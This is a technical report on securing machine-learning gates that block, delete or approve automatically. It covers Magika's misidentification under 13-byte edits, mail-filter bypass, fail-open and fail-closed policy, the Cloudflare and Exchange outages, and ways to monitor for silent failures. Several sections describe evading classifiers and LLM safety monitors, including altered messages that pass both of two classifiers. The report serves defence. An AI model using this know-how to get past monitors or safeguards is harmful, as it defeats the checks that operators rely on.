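# Securing machine-learning verdicts that automatically block, delete or approve

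## What happens between a classifier's score and the action?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. A machine-learning classifier learns how to sort from examples. A developer supplies files labeled "harmful" or "harmless", and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its output matches the labels. A person can read that output and decide what to do, but many systems act on it alone, without human review. Mail services block attachments this way, websites turn away visitors that look like bots, payment processors decline transactions, and coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) get permission to execute commands.

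In this report, a gate is a pipeline in which a classifier's verdict triggers blocking, deletion or approval without a prior human decision. The classifier gives each item a numerical score, which is compared with a cut-off, called the threshold, to produce a discrete verdict such as "harmful" or "harmless". The enforcement point is the software that carries out the verdict by blocking the item, deleting it or letting it through.

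### One attachment, from arrival to log

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a component of Gmail's attachment scanner, which processes hundreds of billions of files every week. Each stage of such a scanner relies on a condition that it does not check, which is what computer security calls trust.

The first stage is capture, which means getting the message to the filter. Many organisations buy filtering from one company and mailboxes from another. They publish an entry in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, that directs senders to the filtering company, which forwards clean mail to the mailbox host. Nothing in this arrangement stops a sender from ignoring the entry and delivering straight to the host, so capture depends on the cooperation of the senders being checked. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unfiltered*, examined 673 .edu and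 928 .com domains that use one of 15 leading filtering services. They tried to open mail sessions from an address outside the filtering service to see whether the host would refuse them. They concluded that a sender could bypass the filter for 80% of the domains. All these domains used hosts that offer a setting to accept mail only from the filter's addresses. But mail flows normally without the setting, so administrators get no sign that it is missing, and some filtering companies' documentation recommends insecure configurations.

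The next step is unpacking. Current Word and Excel files and Android apps are Zip archives that contain other files. The unpacker relies on each file having only one possible interpretation, which the recipient's software will later share. That does not always hold. Fratantonio and colleagues mention polyglots, files that are valid in several formats at once.

The gate then has to identify the file type, because thorough scanners specialise in one format and take too much computing to run on every file. Gmail uses Magika, a small neural network, alongside older tools. Magika's first version reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file and computes a probability for each of 113 types. The file's name also affects how Gmail handles it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) saw Gmail refuse a file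 called sample.exe at upload, while a file ending in .pdf appeared to go directly to the PDF scanner. This stage therefore relies on 1,536 bytes and a name, both of which the sender controls. The same researchers made Magika misidentify 90% of their samples in seven common formats by changing just 13 bytes per file, and the files still worked. A misidentified file can be sent to a scanner built for another format.

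The next step is feature extraction. When Google announced a new scanner for Office documents in 2020, SecurityWeek reported that it had a separate analyser for each file type. The analysers parse the document, look for common attack patterns, extract macros (small programs embedded in a document), undo obfuscation and produce features, the measurements that are the model's only input. If the analyser misses a macro that the recipient's copy of Word will run, no model, however good, can make up for the omission.

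The model computes a score from the features. The score is reliable only if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the ones the developers trained, and today's files resemble the training files.

Someone has to set a threshold before a score can trigger an action. Fratantonio and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.80 worked well for identifying HTML files but gave poor accuracy for PDFs. They therefore set a separate threshold for each file type in Magika, which returns a generic label ("plain text" or "unknown") when no type reaches its threshold. Relying on these thresholds means assuming that the tuning data resembled live traffic and that nobody has changed the settings since. A system may also apply several thresholds, one for file type and another for harmfulness, and combine several scanners. Google's 2020 scanner ran in parallel with older ones, and all of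 them fed what the company called the "final verdict of our decision engine" in a statement quoted by Security Affairs.

The verdict has to travel to the enforcement point, usually as a short message or a label. The enforcement point does not repeat the analysis, so the message must come from the real classifier and refer to the right item, and both programs must use the same labels. Fratantonio and colleagues ran into trouble with this last condition when they compared existing tools. The label for Windows executables changed between two versions of the standard Unix utility `file`, from one ending in "x-dosexec" to one ending in "vnd.microsoft.portable-executable". A rule written to block the old label would match nothing after the upgrade, and no error would appear.

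The enforcement point then acts on the stored attachment, which is assumed to be unchanged since the scanner inspected it. An item can change between inspection and action, an interval called the check-to-use gap. If no usable verdict arrives, the enforcement point must either let the item through (fail-open) or hold it back (fail-closed). Last, the gate writes a log entry. To investigate an error later, an investigator needs that entry to identify the item and record the score, the threshold in force at the time, the verdict and the action taken. If the entry records only the verdict, the investigator cannot tell from it whether the enforcement point followed that verdict.

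### Two kinds of error and one threshold

Suppose a gate has processed 10,000 attachments, and we now know which 1,000 were harmful and which 9,000 were harmless. The counts below are invented. The gate flags every attachment whose score reaches the threshold, and "positive" means "flagged as harmful".

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
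|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 980 | 20 | 450 | 8,550 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 90 | 8,910 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 300 | 9 | 8,991 | 0.1% | 30% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the gate flags, which is 90 out of 9,000 at a threshold of 0.80. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, which is 100 out of 1,000 at the same threshold. All three rows use the same model and the same score for each attachment. Only the threshold changes, and each change lowers one error rate and raises the other. To lower both at once, the developers would need a better model or better features.

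The best row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50 stops 80 more harmful attachments but flags 360 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm (360 divided by 80). Raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 flags 81 fewer harmless attachments but lets 200 more harmful ones through, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a miss.

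Developers often choose the threshold by a different rule. Fratantonio and colleagues fixed precision, the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, at 99%, then took the threshold with the highest recall, the share of true cases the classifier finds (one minus the false-negative rate). A threshold that meets a precision target in one setting may not meet it in another, because precision depends on how common true cases are. In the middle row of the table, precision is 900 out of 990, or 91%. It would fall if harmful attachments were rarer than the one in ten assumed here, even with both error rates unchanged. The test data Fratantonio and colleagues used held nearly all file types in equal numbers, unlike any real mailbox, and they advise users to reweight the results for their own traffic.

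### Blocking, deleting and approving

Blocking stops an item from reaching its destination but doesn't destroy it. When Gmail refuses sample.exe at upload, the sender knows at once and can deliver the file another way. If a gate quarantines a genuine invoice, someone can release it. A wrong block usually causes only a delay, though a bid delayed past its deadline may be worthless.

When a classifier's verdict triggers deletion, a false positive is permanent unless a copy survives elsewhere. With automatic approval, the serious mistake is a false negative, which is often irreversible too. A mail service can withdraw a malicious attachment only before someone opens it and the malware runs. An executed command or a completed money transfer can be just as hard to reverse.

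This makes "err on the side of caution" a poor instruction. A cautious threshold is low for a gate that approves, so that it flags more, but high for a gate that deletes. If a gate deletes whatever it flags and delivers everything else, both false positives and false negatives can do irreversible damage, and no threshold in the table is safe. Changing the action helps more than tuning the threshold. The gate can quarantine at a moderate score, and delete only at a very high score and after a waiting period in which the owner can object. The false-positive rate doesn't change, but most of the errors become repairable.

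### A robust model in an insecure gate

A model is robust if its answers stay right when somebody alters an input to fool it. Security depends on the whole gate, because an attacker can get around even a model that never makes a mistake. The attacker can skip the model's verdict by delivering mail directly to the host, replace it by writing to the channel that carries verdict messages, or have it applied to a different item by swapping the file after inspection.

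Research tends to focus on the model. In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) counted more than 200 papers in two years on attacks against algorithms and their data. They sorted deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems into eleven kinds. Seven involve no unauthorised access, since the attacker submits inputs or training data as a legitimate user would, but with carefully chosen content. The other four violate access rules or a customer's trust in a supplier, for instance by corrupting a model while a customer downloads it, or by exploiting an ordinary bug in the software that runs the model. The distinction is useful because model training can do little about the second group. But none of the eleven kinds covers the direct delivery that Rao and colleagues measured, in which the mail host accepts the message without the sender having to fool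 a model or break into anything.

Gmail's use of Magika shows how a gate can come to depend on a property that nobody promised. According to Nasr and colleagues, Magika's developers never presented it as resistant to attack. Gmail adopted it for its accuracy on ordinary files, but the scanner's security then depended partly on Magika's robustness. The researchers note that no defence has fully removed neural networks' weakness to inputs designed to mislead them. They propose a more modest aim, that the model should no longer be the weakest component. Checking whether a gate meets this aim requires examining its other components too.

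### Three demands from 1972

Computer security has an old standard for software that decides what to allow. In 1972, a panel advising the US Air Force considered computers shared by users with different security clearances, where a user with a legitimate account might be hostile. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) described the panel's solution, a reference monitor that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

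Anderson applied these three demands to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine, and it failed all of them. Most of it ran in a mode that suspended memory checks, testers had repeatedly broken into it, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse fully. He also concluded that if the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The same applies to a mail gate's list of exempt senders, or to a rule that chooses a scanner by file extension.

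A gate can meet the first two demands with conventional engineering. A learned model does badly on the third, verification, even when it is as small as Magika, whose weights occupy only 1 MB. Verification requires a statement of correct behaviour to compare the program with. A reference monitor has its list of permissions, but there is no such list for "harmful attachment", and if someone could write one, there would be little reason to learn the rule from examples. Testing also cannot cover every possible input. Magika's input of 1,536 bytes can take 256 to the power of 1,536 different values, a number with 3,700 digits. Its developers measured an accuracy of about 99% on 1.2 million files, which is good evidence about ordinary files but did not rule out the 13-byte changes.

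A failed attempt to fool a classifier leaves its security unknown. Anderson made the same point about systems in which "tiger teams" found nothing. These groups of testers had been breaking into commercial systems, including some that supposedly had extra security controls.

A designer can still meet the third demand for part of the gate by keeping the model outside the part that needs verification. The code that captures an item, ties a verdict to that exact item, and refuses delivery without a verdict can be short and follow fixed rules. Complete analysis is feasible for this code but not for the model. It would show that the gate obeys its verdicts, but the rate of wrong verdicts would still have to be measured.

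## What should happen when the classifier gives no usable answer?

An enforcement point that acts on every verdict also needs a rule for items that never receive one. The model can crash, take too long, or fail to read its settings file, and the enforcement point still has to do something with the item. Developers often make this choice by accident when they write code that assumes a verdict will always arrive.

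### Missing answers and wrong answers

In fault-tolerant computing, a fault is a cause, such as a bug, and an error is the incorrect state it produces inside the system (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, 2004). A failure occurs when the error causes the user to get incorrect service. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and one component's failure is a fault for any component that relies on it.

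The taxonomy sorts failures partly by what the user receives. In a content failure the information is wrong, and in a timing failure it arrives too early or too late. In a halt, the output stops changing or there is no output at all. Whether anyone gets a warning is a separate matter. A failure is signalled if some mechanism in the system detects it and raises an alarm, and otherwise it is unsignalled. The detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real failure. For a gate, this gives four main cases:

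| | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | The scanner reports that it could not start | The scanner stops, and items wait or pass unscanned |
| Wrong answer | A check finds a score outside the permitted range and raises an alarm | Every item gets the same default score, which looks like a real one |

The term "silent failure" has several meanings. For Avižienis and colleagues, it means that a component delivers nothing, and a fail-silent system is one that fails only in this way, to an acceptable extent. This can be useful because other components can notice when an expected message doesn't arrive, while a wrong message looks like any other. Security writers usually mean a failure that nobody notices. *Silent Blindness* (Zeraatkar, Kamran et al., 2026), a study of simulated hardware faults in malware detectors, uses "silent" for faults that leave the detection and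 false-alarm rates practically unchanged, and notes that the older meaning is different. From here on, a silent failure is a wrong or default answer that carries no sign that anything is broken. A detected failure is a fault that produces a signal the rest of the system can act on.

The enforcement point can fail open (let the item through) or fail closed (hold it back) as a matter of policy only if it detects that the verdict is missing. Neither policy is the same as "fail-safe", a term that Avižienis and colleagues reserve for systems whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent. For example, a fail-closed gate is unsafe if it blocks everyone from a hospital's emergency page.

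### One oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that relays traffic between websites and their visitors. Its machine-learning model scores each request by how likely it is to have come from a person rather than a program. Cloudflare treats a score of 1 as automated, 2 to 29 as probably automated, and 30 to 99 as probably human. This scale runs in the opposite direction to the one in the attachment example above, so site owners who want to stop bots block requests with low scores. Each customer chooses the threshold and the action.

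This gate broke on 18 November 2025, and Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed post-mortem the same day. The model depends on a file that lists its features. A database query rebuilds the file every five minutes so that the model can keep up with new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions, and the query began to see a second set of tables underneath the ones it normally read. The query did not specify which set it wanted, so it returned duplicate rows. The model was using about 60 features, and the software that loaded the file had reserved memory for at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit. (Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled, although going from 60 to more than 200 is more than a tripling. The post-mortem does not explain the difference.)

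The consequences depended on which version of Cloudflare's proxy, the program that relays requests, a customer was using. In the new version, the code that checked the limit returned an error that the calling code did not handle, so the program stopped and visitors saw an error page. The old version produced no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while customers whose rules did not use the score saw no effect.

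According to Cloudflare's *Bot score* documentation, a score of 0 means that the system did not evaluate the request, for instance because another feature had already redirected it. A rule that blocks every score under 30 will still match that request, but a rule that blocks only a score of 1, like one of Cloudflare's sample rules, will not. Two site owners could therefore treat the same missing answer in opposite ways, one failing closed (blocking the request) and the other failing open (letting it through), without either having chosen to.

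The same fault thus caused a detected failure in the new proxy and an undetected one in the old. In *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, recorded HTTP 500 responses, which indicate a server fault. A count of these errors would miss the old proxy's mistakes, because a visitor blocked by a customer's rule gets an ordinary refusal.

Even the detected failure took a long time to diagnose. An automated test caught it at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors on customer traffic, but the team was not confident of the cause until about 13:37. The permission change had reached only part of the database cluster, so each rebuild could produce a good or bad file, depending on where the query ran. As a result, the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside the company's infrastructure, happened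 to go down at the same time. Both problems led the team to suspect a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. An alarm that identified the rejected file and the limit it broke would probably have shortened the search.

At 13:05, engineers moved two internal services to an older version of the proxy, where the damage was smaller. At 14:24, they stopped the creation and distribution of new feature files. They then inserted a known-good file by hand and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, and the remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

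The handling of the failure caused some of the damage. Cloudflare's debugging tools attached extra information to every uncaught error, which used so much processor time that responses slowed. The customer dashboard's login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which had also failed. Most customers therefore could not log in, even to switch off a rule that was blocking their visitors. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries slowed the dashboard again until about 15:30.

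### A date that stopped the mail

The Exchange Server bug of 1 January 2022 was a more uniform failure. Microsoft's support note *Email stuck in queue* dates the start to 00:01 UTC and lists all on-premises Exchange servers as affected. The malware scanner's data carried a version number built from the date. That day's number was 2,201,010,001 (year 22, month 01, day 01 and a serial number). My TechDecisions, a trade news site relaying BleepingComputer's analysis, reported that Exchange tried to store this number in a signed 32-bit variable, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Dates in 2022 were the first to produce numbers above that limit, so the fault did not appear until New Year.

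In a statement quoted by My TechDecisions, Microsoft's Exchange team said the version check was "causing the malware engine to crash", which left messages stuck in queues. The crash did not depend on how the scanner recognised malware, so a learned model in the same position would have stopped too. The server did at least log the scan process's failure to start. Wesselius (2022), in *The FIP-FS Scan Process failed initialisation*, quoted the event log entry, which gave the reason as "Unspecified error".

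Exchange failed closed, meaning it did not deliver messages it had not scanned. This policy is fairly mild for mail, because the server can queue messages and deliver them later. Website visitors cannot wait for hours, so a fail-closed web gate has to refuse their requests.

But a delay does more harm the longer it lasts. Microsoft had no fix yet when Wesselius wrote his post on New Year's Day, and the workaround he gave was to disable malware scanning on every server and restart the mail service. Administrators who did this to get their mail moving again turned a fail-closed gate into a fail-open one by hand, and mail was then delivered without that scan.

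A spare scanner of the same kind would not have helped, because every server ran the same code and reached the same date. Avižienis and colleagues call such failures, which stem from similar errors in several components, common-mode failures. If Exchange had rejected the new scanner data and kept the previous day's, whose version number still fitted into the variable, the scanner could probably have kept working with a slightly outdated list of threats.

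### Causing the missing answer on purpose

Both of these failures were accidents, but an attacker can deliberately prevent an answer by overloading the gate. If the gate fails open under load, the attacker gets past the classifier without having to fool it, and if it fails closed, the attacker can stop everyone else's traffic.

In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of attack on systems that chain several models together. In their main test, a detector looked for people and cars in traffic-camera images. Each person it found went to a face recogniser, and each car to a licence-plate reader that needed about 32 times as much computation per item. The researchers altered images slightly so that the detector reported large numbers of cars that were not there, and the plate reader had to process all of them. The weak point was the connection between the models, which did not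 limit how much work one image could create.

The researchers measured how many images the system finished per second, first with ordinary images and then with altered ones under several defences:

| Test | Images per second | Calls to the plate reader | Detections dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Altered images, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Stricter detection threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
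| Stricter threshold, processing in batches | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Processing in batches, limited queue | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
| Stricter threshold, limited queue | 0.291 | 215 | 5,361 |
| All three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The stricter threshold did little because most of the false detections came with high confidence. Batching made each call more efficient but did not reduce the number of calls. Only a limited queue, which discards new work when full, restored much of the speed, and it did so by discarding 96.1% to 96.7% of the detections. Li and colleagues conclude that a camera system in this state would fail to record about 96% of passing vehicles while its throughput looked normal. That figure is an extrapolation, because every image in the test was altered. Nearly all the discarded detections were therefore false, and the test did not measure how many real vehicles would be lost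 in mixed traffic. The concern is still reasonable, because the queue cannot distinguish real detections from false ones, and the loss goes unnoticed unless the system reports what it discards.

Further tests mixed ordinary and altered images. One altered image in a hundred cut throughput from 0.662 to 0.319 images per second. Adding random noise to every image before detection raised it to 0.579, and smoothing the images raised it to 0.523. With ten altered images in a hundred, throughput fell to 0.037, and the same treatments raised it only to 0.160 and 0.183. A separate classifier, trained to filter out altered images, caught the single altered image in a hundred in three of five runs. In the other two, throughput stayed near 0.30.

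These were laboratory tests on a traffic-camera system, and the most damaging attacks assumed full access to the models. In simpler versions of five such systems, an attacker with full access increased computation by a factor of several hundred to 2,407. An attacker who had to prepare the images on a substitute model increased it by a factor of 3.6 to 58. It is unknown how far these numbers apply to mail or malware gates, but those gates have the same structure, since one attachment can unpack into many files that each go to a specialist scanner.

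Li and colleagues propose, but did not test, limiting the work each route through the system can do, watching for unusual shifts of traffic between routes, and reserving the routes that require the most work for inputs with some record of trustworthiness. The limit looks the most useful for a gate, because exceeding it is a failure the gate can detect. The gate can then hold the affected items while other traffic continues.

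### Design rules

An error should never look like a score. The message to the enforcement point needs a status, such as "scored", "timed out" or "model unavailable", and should contain a score only if the status is "scored". A rule about low scores then cannot match an item that has none. *Code Orange* (2025), which set out Cloudflare's first repair plan, concluded that when the bot module failed, the proxy should have let traffic pass with "a passable classification". This would have spared real visitors, but an invented passing score is just as hard to recognise as an invented failing one. The mistakes would have become false negatives, which produce fewer complaints. It is better to let the request through and record that it had no score.

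A status field cannot catch a wrong score that falls within the permitted range, so other detection methods are needed. According to a Cloudflare status notice copied in IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025), an incorrect bot score of 1 led to extra blocked traffic for customers on 3 December 2025. Pingoru's *Cloudflare incident* (2026) reproduces a notice about wrong scores for legitimate requests on 3 June 2026.

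A gate should also keep its last working configuration. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* follow-up of 2026 calls this "fail stale". The bot module now refuses a file it cannot read and keeps the old one, and it fails open only if no old file is available. Cloudflare also sends most configuration changes to a small part of its network first and reverses them automatically if errors rise. The old file gets less useful with time because bots change their behaviour, which is why Cloudflare rebuilds it every few minutes. A gate that falls back on old settings therefore needs a maximum age for them and an alarm at the first refusal, or it could run on outdated settings for months without anyone knowing.

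Each verdict needs a deadline. Once it passes, the enforcement point treats the verdict as missing, so a slow classifier counts as a detected failure. Senders can influence how long an item takes, so a timeout should not approve anything irreversible. The limits should apply to each item and each sender, so that a slow-to-process attachment times out alone instead of delaying the whole queue. Retries also need a limit, as the backlog on Cloudflare's dashboard showed.

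The choice between fail-open and fail-closed depends on what the gate controls. Suppose a share *p* of items is harmful, letting a harmful item through causes a loss *M*, and holding back a harmless one causes a loss *H*. The expected loss per item is *p* × *M* for failing open and (1 − *p*) × *H* for failing closed. Failing open is better as long as *M*/*H* is less than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, failing closed is justified only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad as a wrongly held item. But an attacker who caused the outage will send harmful items while it lasts. If half the traffic becomes harmful, the threshold drops from 999 to 1. A fail-open policy based on ordinary traffic can therefore be wrong during an attack, so it should have a time limit.

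The costs also depend on whether somebody can undo the action, so one organisation may need several defaults:

| Action awaiting a verdict | What to do without one | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a public web page | Let the request through and log it as unscored | One visit by a bot usually does little harm |
| Delivering an email | Queue it for a limited time, then deliver the text and quarantine the attachment | A short delay is cheap, but a long one is not |
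| Admitting a user to an internal application | Refuse, with a separate route for emergencies | An intruder can do lasting damage |
| Deleting a file | Keep the file and restrict access to it | The gate can still delete it later |
| Running a coding agent's command | Do not run it, and ask a person | Nobody may be able to reverse the effects |

Card payments have fallback arrangements of their own for times when the usual authorisation is out of reach.

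Operators will override a fail-closed gate if it stays closed long enough, so the designer should give them a safer option than switching everything off. An override can apply to one action, expire after a set time, and log the items it lets through so the scanner can check them later. It must also work while the gate is broken. During Cloudflare's outages, the company's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation routes for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

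## How can a silent failure be made visible?

Deadlines and status fields cannot catch a wrong verdict that arrives on time and in the right format, as when Cloudflare's old proxy gave every request a score of zero. To find such a fault, an operator has to compare the gate's verdicts with independent evidence of what they should be. Good evidence takes time and effort to collect, so most monitoring relies on signals that are easier to get, each of which misses some faults.

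### What a broken detector looks like from outside

Zeraatkar and colleagues measured how often a damaged hardware malware detector still appears healthy. These detectors are small classifiers built into a chip. They read the processor's performance counters, which count events inside the processor while a program runs, and flag programs whose counts resemble those of malware. The researchers simulated one fault at a time in 140 trained detectors, each using between 2 and 16 counters. Some faults permanently set one of the detector's internal decisions to yes or no, as a short circuit might, and others flipped a single bit in a stored number. After each fault, the researchers ran the detector on the same 7,400 samples and compared its recall and false-positive rate with those of the undamaged version.

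They put each fault into the first class in this list that fitted:

| Class | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|
| Noisy | The detector gives no well-formed decision, so a simple format check can catch the fault |
| Evasion | Recall falls by at least 5 percentage points |
| Denial of service | The false-positive rate rises by at least 5 points |
| Silent | Recall and the false-positive rate both change by less than 0.1 point |
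| Degraded | Anything else |

An evasion fault can also go unnoticed in a live gate, where nobody knows the true recall. The study's abstract uses the more precise term "metric-silent" for silent faults.

The effects of a fault depend heavily on the detector's design, as two detectors that each read four counters show. J48 is a decision tree, which reaches its verdict through a series of yes-or-no comparisons. It had 3,910 places where a fault could occur. Only 3.9% of the faults caused evasion and 51.5% were metric-silent, but the worst one cut recall from 97.0% to 36.9%. The SGD detector multiplies each counter by a learned weight and adds up the results. It had only 25 possible faults, of which 28% caused evasion and 44% caused denial of service. None was metric-silent, and one flipped bit reduced recall to zero.

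The difference comes from how many decisions each part affects. A program passes through only a few of a tree's comparisons, so a fault in a rarely used branch changes few verdicts, whereas every weight is used in every program's score. A fault's position within a tree matters for the same reason. In the tree detectors examined by depth, a fault in the first comparison lowered recall by 19.5 points on average, while faults more than ten levels down had almost no effect.

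The study's main averages cover the 128 detectors that completed the tests. In tree detectors, an average of 5.7% of faults caused evasion and 70.2% were metric-silent. In detectors built from weights, which include linear models and neural networks, the averages were 14.3% and 30.9%. Including another 12 detectors whose tests ran out of time changes the tree averages to 5.3% and 72.3%. The abstract uses these tree averages, while the conclusion uses those for the 128 detectors.

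By definition, a metric-silent fault does little harm on the test samples. But stable error rates do not prove that a detector is intact, because individual verdicts can change while the totals stay level. A detector might start to miss one family of malware while catching a few more samples of another. The exact percentages may not carry over to other gates, or even to real chips, because the researchers injected faults into a model of each detector's structure rather than testing physical faults or simulating the circuits gate by gate.

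Bagging, a form of redundancy, trains ten versions of a classifier on different samples of the data and gives each an equal vote. It lowered the share of evasion faults in 26 of 27 matched comparisons with completed tests. AdaBoost, which gives its classifiers unequal votes, raised the share in two. But when the other classifiers outvote a broken one, they also hide its failure, so the system should report any classifier that keeps disagreeing with the rest.

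Zeraatkar and colleagues also predict that protecting only the 16 most important of the J48 detector's 115 units would reduce the worst loss of recall from 60.1 points to 3.3. This assumes that the protection corrects every fault in those units, and it would add about 35% to the detector's chip area. Detecting a fault takes less chip area than correcting it, since running two copies of a unit and comparing their outputs adds about half as much area as running the three copies needed to outvote an error. For a gate, detection is often enough, because a mismatch can trigger a switch to a different scanner.

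### How many labelled items does it take?

The most direct test of a live gate is to collect items, establish which were really harmful, and calculate recall. Suppose recall is normally *p* and an operator wants to notice a fall of ε. Zeraatkar and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of labelled items required:

*n* ≈ 7.8 × *p*(1 − *p*) / ε²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much results vary from item to item. The 7.8 comes from choosing a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. In a normal distribution, these correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and 7.8 is roughly the square of their sum. Because ε is squared, a drop one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many items to detect.

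For a gate with 95% recall, the formula gives these numbers:

| Fall in recall | Labelled malicious items | Items to label if 1 in 1,000 is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 150 | about 150,000 |
| 1 point | about 3,700 | about 3.7 million |
| 0.1 point | about 370,000 | about 370 million |

The last column shows why most operators who label a random sample by hand cannot achieve even the second row. They can save effort by sampling more heavily from items that look suspicious, then weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. But labeling only the items that the gate flagged would reveal false positives and no misses, because the gate let every missed item through.

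Labels also arrive late. A mail service may learn that an attachment was malicious only when someone reports an infection, and some victims never report one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) notes that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, which can take days or weeks. Delayed labels are still the best evidence of how accurate the gate was, but they arrive too late to prevent the mistakes it has already made.

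### Signals that arrive sooner

A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in railways, where a system treats a component as faulty if it exchanges no information for many cycles. A watchdog timer measures how long each answer takes and raises an alarm if the time is unusually long or short. It might catch a classifier that answers too quickly because it skipped most of its work. Both checks use few resources, but neither catches a wrong answer that arrives at the normal speed. A timer also needs new limits whenever the hardware changes, so Khokhar and colleagues left timers out of their experiments.

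A heartbeat can continue while the scanner is stuck if a separate part of the program sends it. Sending the heartbeat only after the gate has handled a canary item, a test item with a known correct verdict, is safer. The canary should enter where ordinary items enter, and the test should confirm what happened to it at the other end. The test can then reveal faults in unpacking, the verdict channel or the enforcement point, as well as in the model. It needs both harmful-looking and harmless canaries, because a gate that blocks everything would pass a test with only harmful-looking ones.

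Canary items are efficient because the operator already knows the healthy gate's verdict on each one. Suppose a fault makes the gate miss 5% of the malware it used to catch. With 32 canaries drawn at random from that malware, the chance that at least one verdict changes is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If the fault affects only 0.1% of the malware, about 1,600 canaries give an 80% chance. These numbers are far smaller than the 150 and 370,000 in the table, and the canaries need to be labeled only once.

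The calculation assumes that the canaries are a fair sample, which they seldom are. Sending the same 32 files every minute does not improve coverage, because an unchanged classifier gives the same file the same answer each time. In a decision tree, a canary tests only the comparisons it passes through. If a fixed signature catches the canary first, the canary does not test the model at all. The set therefore needs examples of each file type, malware family and rule, and some of them should change regularly. At Starling Bank, whose automated screening checked customers against only part of the sanctions list, a test name from each part could have exposed the gap. Canaries cannot reveal a weakness to new kinds of attack, because they are based on what the operator already knows.

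Another approach is to monitor the distribution of scores. If a gate normally gives most items low scores and suddenly gives many high ones, either the traffic or the gate has changed. Leong tested this with four classifiers that screen messages to language models for harmful content. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample and raised an alarm when the largest gap between the two distributions exceeded a limit. In each of 800 simulated runs, the traffic switched at a set point from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a comparison stream with no switch. When it compared the latest 100 scores, the alarm came about 40 messages after the switch on average.

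This was an easier task than finding a broken classifier, because the classifiers were working and the traffic changed completely. The study is also a preprint by a single author, and its current version lists nineteen corrections to the previous one. Its results are more useful as evidence of where monitoring fails:

- **Gradual or partial changes.** In a simulation with one classifier, the monitor needed about 20% of the messages to change before it detected the change in 80% of runs. A method that adds up small deviations over time worked at 4%, but only after about 930 messages.
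- **Items that fool the classifier.** When a classifier scored harmful messages as safe, its score distribution looked normal. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs.
- **Varied but harmless traffic.** For one classifier, a mixture of harmless messages from several sources raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%.

This check would also miss a fault that attaches each score to the wrong item, because the overall distribution of scores would stay the same.

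Leong also found a failure that resembles Cloudflare's zero scores. Some language models generate hidden reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (fragments of words) per reply, three such models used as classifiers gave no valid score for any of the 100 test messages. The replies were empty, and the software treated them as a default score. An operator who tracks the share of valid replies would see this immediately.

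The operator can also send items to a second classifier and look for disagreements. Leong calls this second classifier a "canary", although it is not a planted test item. With one pair of classifiers, the comparison flagged 37 of 49 harmful messages that an attacker had altered to make the first classifier score them as safe. It flagged only 1 of 50 when both classifiers already rated the content harmful. A gate would still block such content, but the disagreement check would give no warning of an attack. In another test, an attacker who had full access to both models and targeted both got 11 of 20 messages past them.

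Comparing two detectors doesn't reveal a mistake that both make, and such shared mistakes are more common than they would be if the detectors erred independently. In the experiments of Khokhar and colleagues, a decision tree was wrong on 10.4% of items, averaged over three datasets, and a logistic regression (a weight-based classifier) that rejected low-confidence items was wrong on 8.4%. Both were wrong on about 6% of items, compared with less than 1% if their errors had been independent. The two classifiers were trained on the same data, and the test included types of attack and failure that neither had seen. A second detector is more useful if it has different training data and examines different features.

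Since each signal covers different faults, a gate needs several of them. The table gives the likely result for five typical faults:

| Fault | Heartbeat | Canary items | Score monitoring | Second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
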